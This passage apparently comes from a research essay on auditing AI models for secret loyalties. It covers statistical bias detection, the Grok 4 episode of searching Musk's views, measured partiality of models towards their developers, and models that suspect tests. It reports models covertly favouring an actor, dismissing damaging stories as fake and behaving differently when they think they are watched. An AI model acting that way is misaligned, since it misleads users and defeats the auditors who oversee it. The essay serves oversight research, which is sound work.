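A bias that appears in few conversations may be an accident of training, or someone may have introduced it deliberately. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. They are mainly concerned with models that someone has deliberately made secretly loyal.

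They argue that a specific beneficiary gives defenders a place to start looking. An auditor can list the actors most likely to want a model biased in their favor, write situations in which each one's interests are at stake, and compare the model's answers with its answers about matched actors. Suppose a model mentions a scandal in 45% of answers about company X and a similar scandal in 60% of answers about company Y. The scandal at X may be less famous. If models from other developers mention the two scandals in 55% and 60% of answers, fame could explain 5 points of the gap, and the other 10 are particular to the first model. The difference between the two gaps has twice the variance of a single gap, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about twice as many answers in each of the four sets.

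*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that, in experiments, audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs mostly missed narrow loyalties, although knowing the beneficiary improved detection.

An episode in July 2025 shows how narrow an unintended preference can be. Users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and the answer was "Israel". In another user's conversation, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok wrote a long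 comparison of both sides.

The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok ran similar searches when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Grok's standing instructions did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had connected its identity as an xAI product with the company's owner, and xAI later gave much the same explanation. The company then added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

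An audit that used only impersonal wording or everyday questions could have missed this behaviour. Users discovered the connection to Musk because they could read the searches. They could not have seen it from the answer "Israel" alone.

### Do models favour their developers?

A model's own developer is an obvious candidate for a list of beneficiaries. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompt templates, for example to ask whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other models graded how favourable each answer was to the company on a scale from 1 to 5.

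The analysis allowed for the possibility that some models give more favourable answers in general, some stories are less damaging, and some graders and templates produce higher scores. It defined partiality as the extra favour a company's models showed towards that company. A partiality of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the others.

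| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results remained significant after a Holm correction. The effects were about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI on the five-point scale, which a reader of one answer would hardly notice. The graders did not detectably favour their own developers. Finke and Casper registered the analysis in advance, so they probably did not choose the test to suit the results. But the test shuffled individual answers rather than whole stories, so the intervals may be too narrow for new stories, especially for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had few stories.

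The results do not show that anyone intended the partiality. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained it into the model deliberately or by accident (for instance, by training on its employees' writing), or that the model might have developed it independently.

Matching the prompts more closely can change the result. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), models read the same social media post with different companies tagged and estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2035. Two GPT models gave the same estimate whether the post tagged OpenAI or another company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower estimate when it tagged Google. This comparison is cleaner than one between different scandals, but it covers only one post, and the question hardly affects the company's reputation.

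### Models that suspect a test

An audit can also miss a bias if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by tempting it to misbehave. The figure does not cover bias audits, and a model may be less suspicious of an ordinary question about a town's volunteers.

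A model can also notice a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that the same model's suspicion of a test appeared to influence a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

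In the worst case, a model would treat groups A and B alike whenever it suspected a test, which would also dilute the bias an audit measures. If it suspected a test in 96% of the audit's conversations, a 15-point gap would shrink to an average of 0.6 points.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could also enlarge a gap. Two Claude models in the study by Finke and Casper sometimes said that they might be in a test with made-up documents, particularly when a story was newer than their training data. A keyword search found doubts about whether the story was real in 22% of Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Dismissing a negative story as fake protects the company, so some of the partiality towards Anthropic may come from suspicion. There was a weak trend for the newest models to be the least partial, which might mean that they are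 fairer or that they are better at recognising tests. For example, partiality was 0.031 for GPT-5.5 and 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o.

### Samples of real conversations

Finke and Casper suggest using prompts based on real users' questions. These should look less like tests. Real conversations also include subjects that no auditor would have thought of, and they show how common each subject is. Comparing raw logs gives confounded results, but an auditor can take the real questions and swap the groups, as Eloundou and colleagues did with users' names.

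Detecting a narrow bias involves a large loss of privacy because it requires searching many conversations. If one conversation in a thousand concerns group B, auditors must search about 3.5 million to find 3,460 of them, and nearly all the rest are irrelevant to the audit. Some will contain medical, financial or family details. Stratifying by type of user may also require a record of each user's religion or ethnicity, which the company may have had good reasons not to collect.

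A company can reduce the risk by running the analysis itself and publishing only counts, but outsiders then have to trust it. It can also withhold counts for very small strata, where a reader might be able to identify individual users. But those are also the strata where a narrow bias could go unnoticed.

### Few beneficiaries, many circumstances

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026) argues for optimism because few actors are plausible beneficiaries, and defenders need to catch a loyalty only once for each actor. Different companies' models are also unlikely to have the same secret loyalty, so auditors can compare them.

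The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose an auditor tests 50 beneficiaries on 20 topics in ten languages, which makes 10,000 comparisons. To detect a 15-point gap after a Bonferroni correction, each comparison needs about 650 answers about the beneficiary and 650 about a matched control, or 13 million answers in total. That is expensive but possible, since Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts in their audit of identity signals. But if the gap affects only 5% of the conversations within a topic and language, the total rises to about 5 billion. Narrowing the list of beneficiaries therefore doesn't help much if the bias could depend on any of a large number of circumstances.

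Comparing models from different companies works well when each model favours a different actor, as in the study of corporate controversies. It fails when the models share a bias, which may happen because their training text overlaps. Noels and colleagues' search for political omissions had the same limitation. Good controls are also hard to find for some beneficiaries, since no other politician or state has quite the same record.

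The optimistic case is therefore convincing for loyalties that affect a whole topic or language, but much weaker for narrower ones. Detecting narrower loyalties may require evidence beyond answer statistics, such as the displayed searches that exposed Grok's behaviour. But this kind of evidence may become less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's undesirable actions are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.
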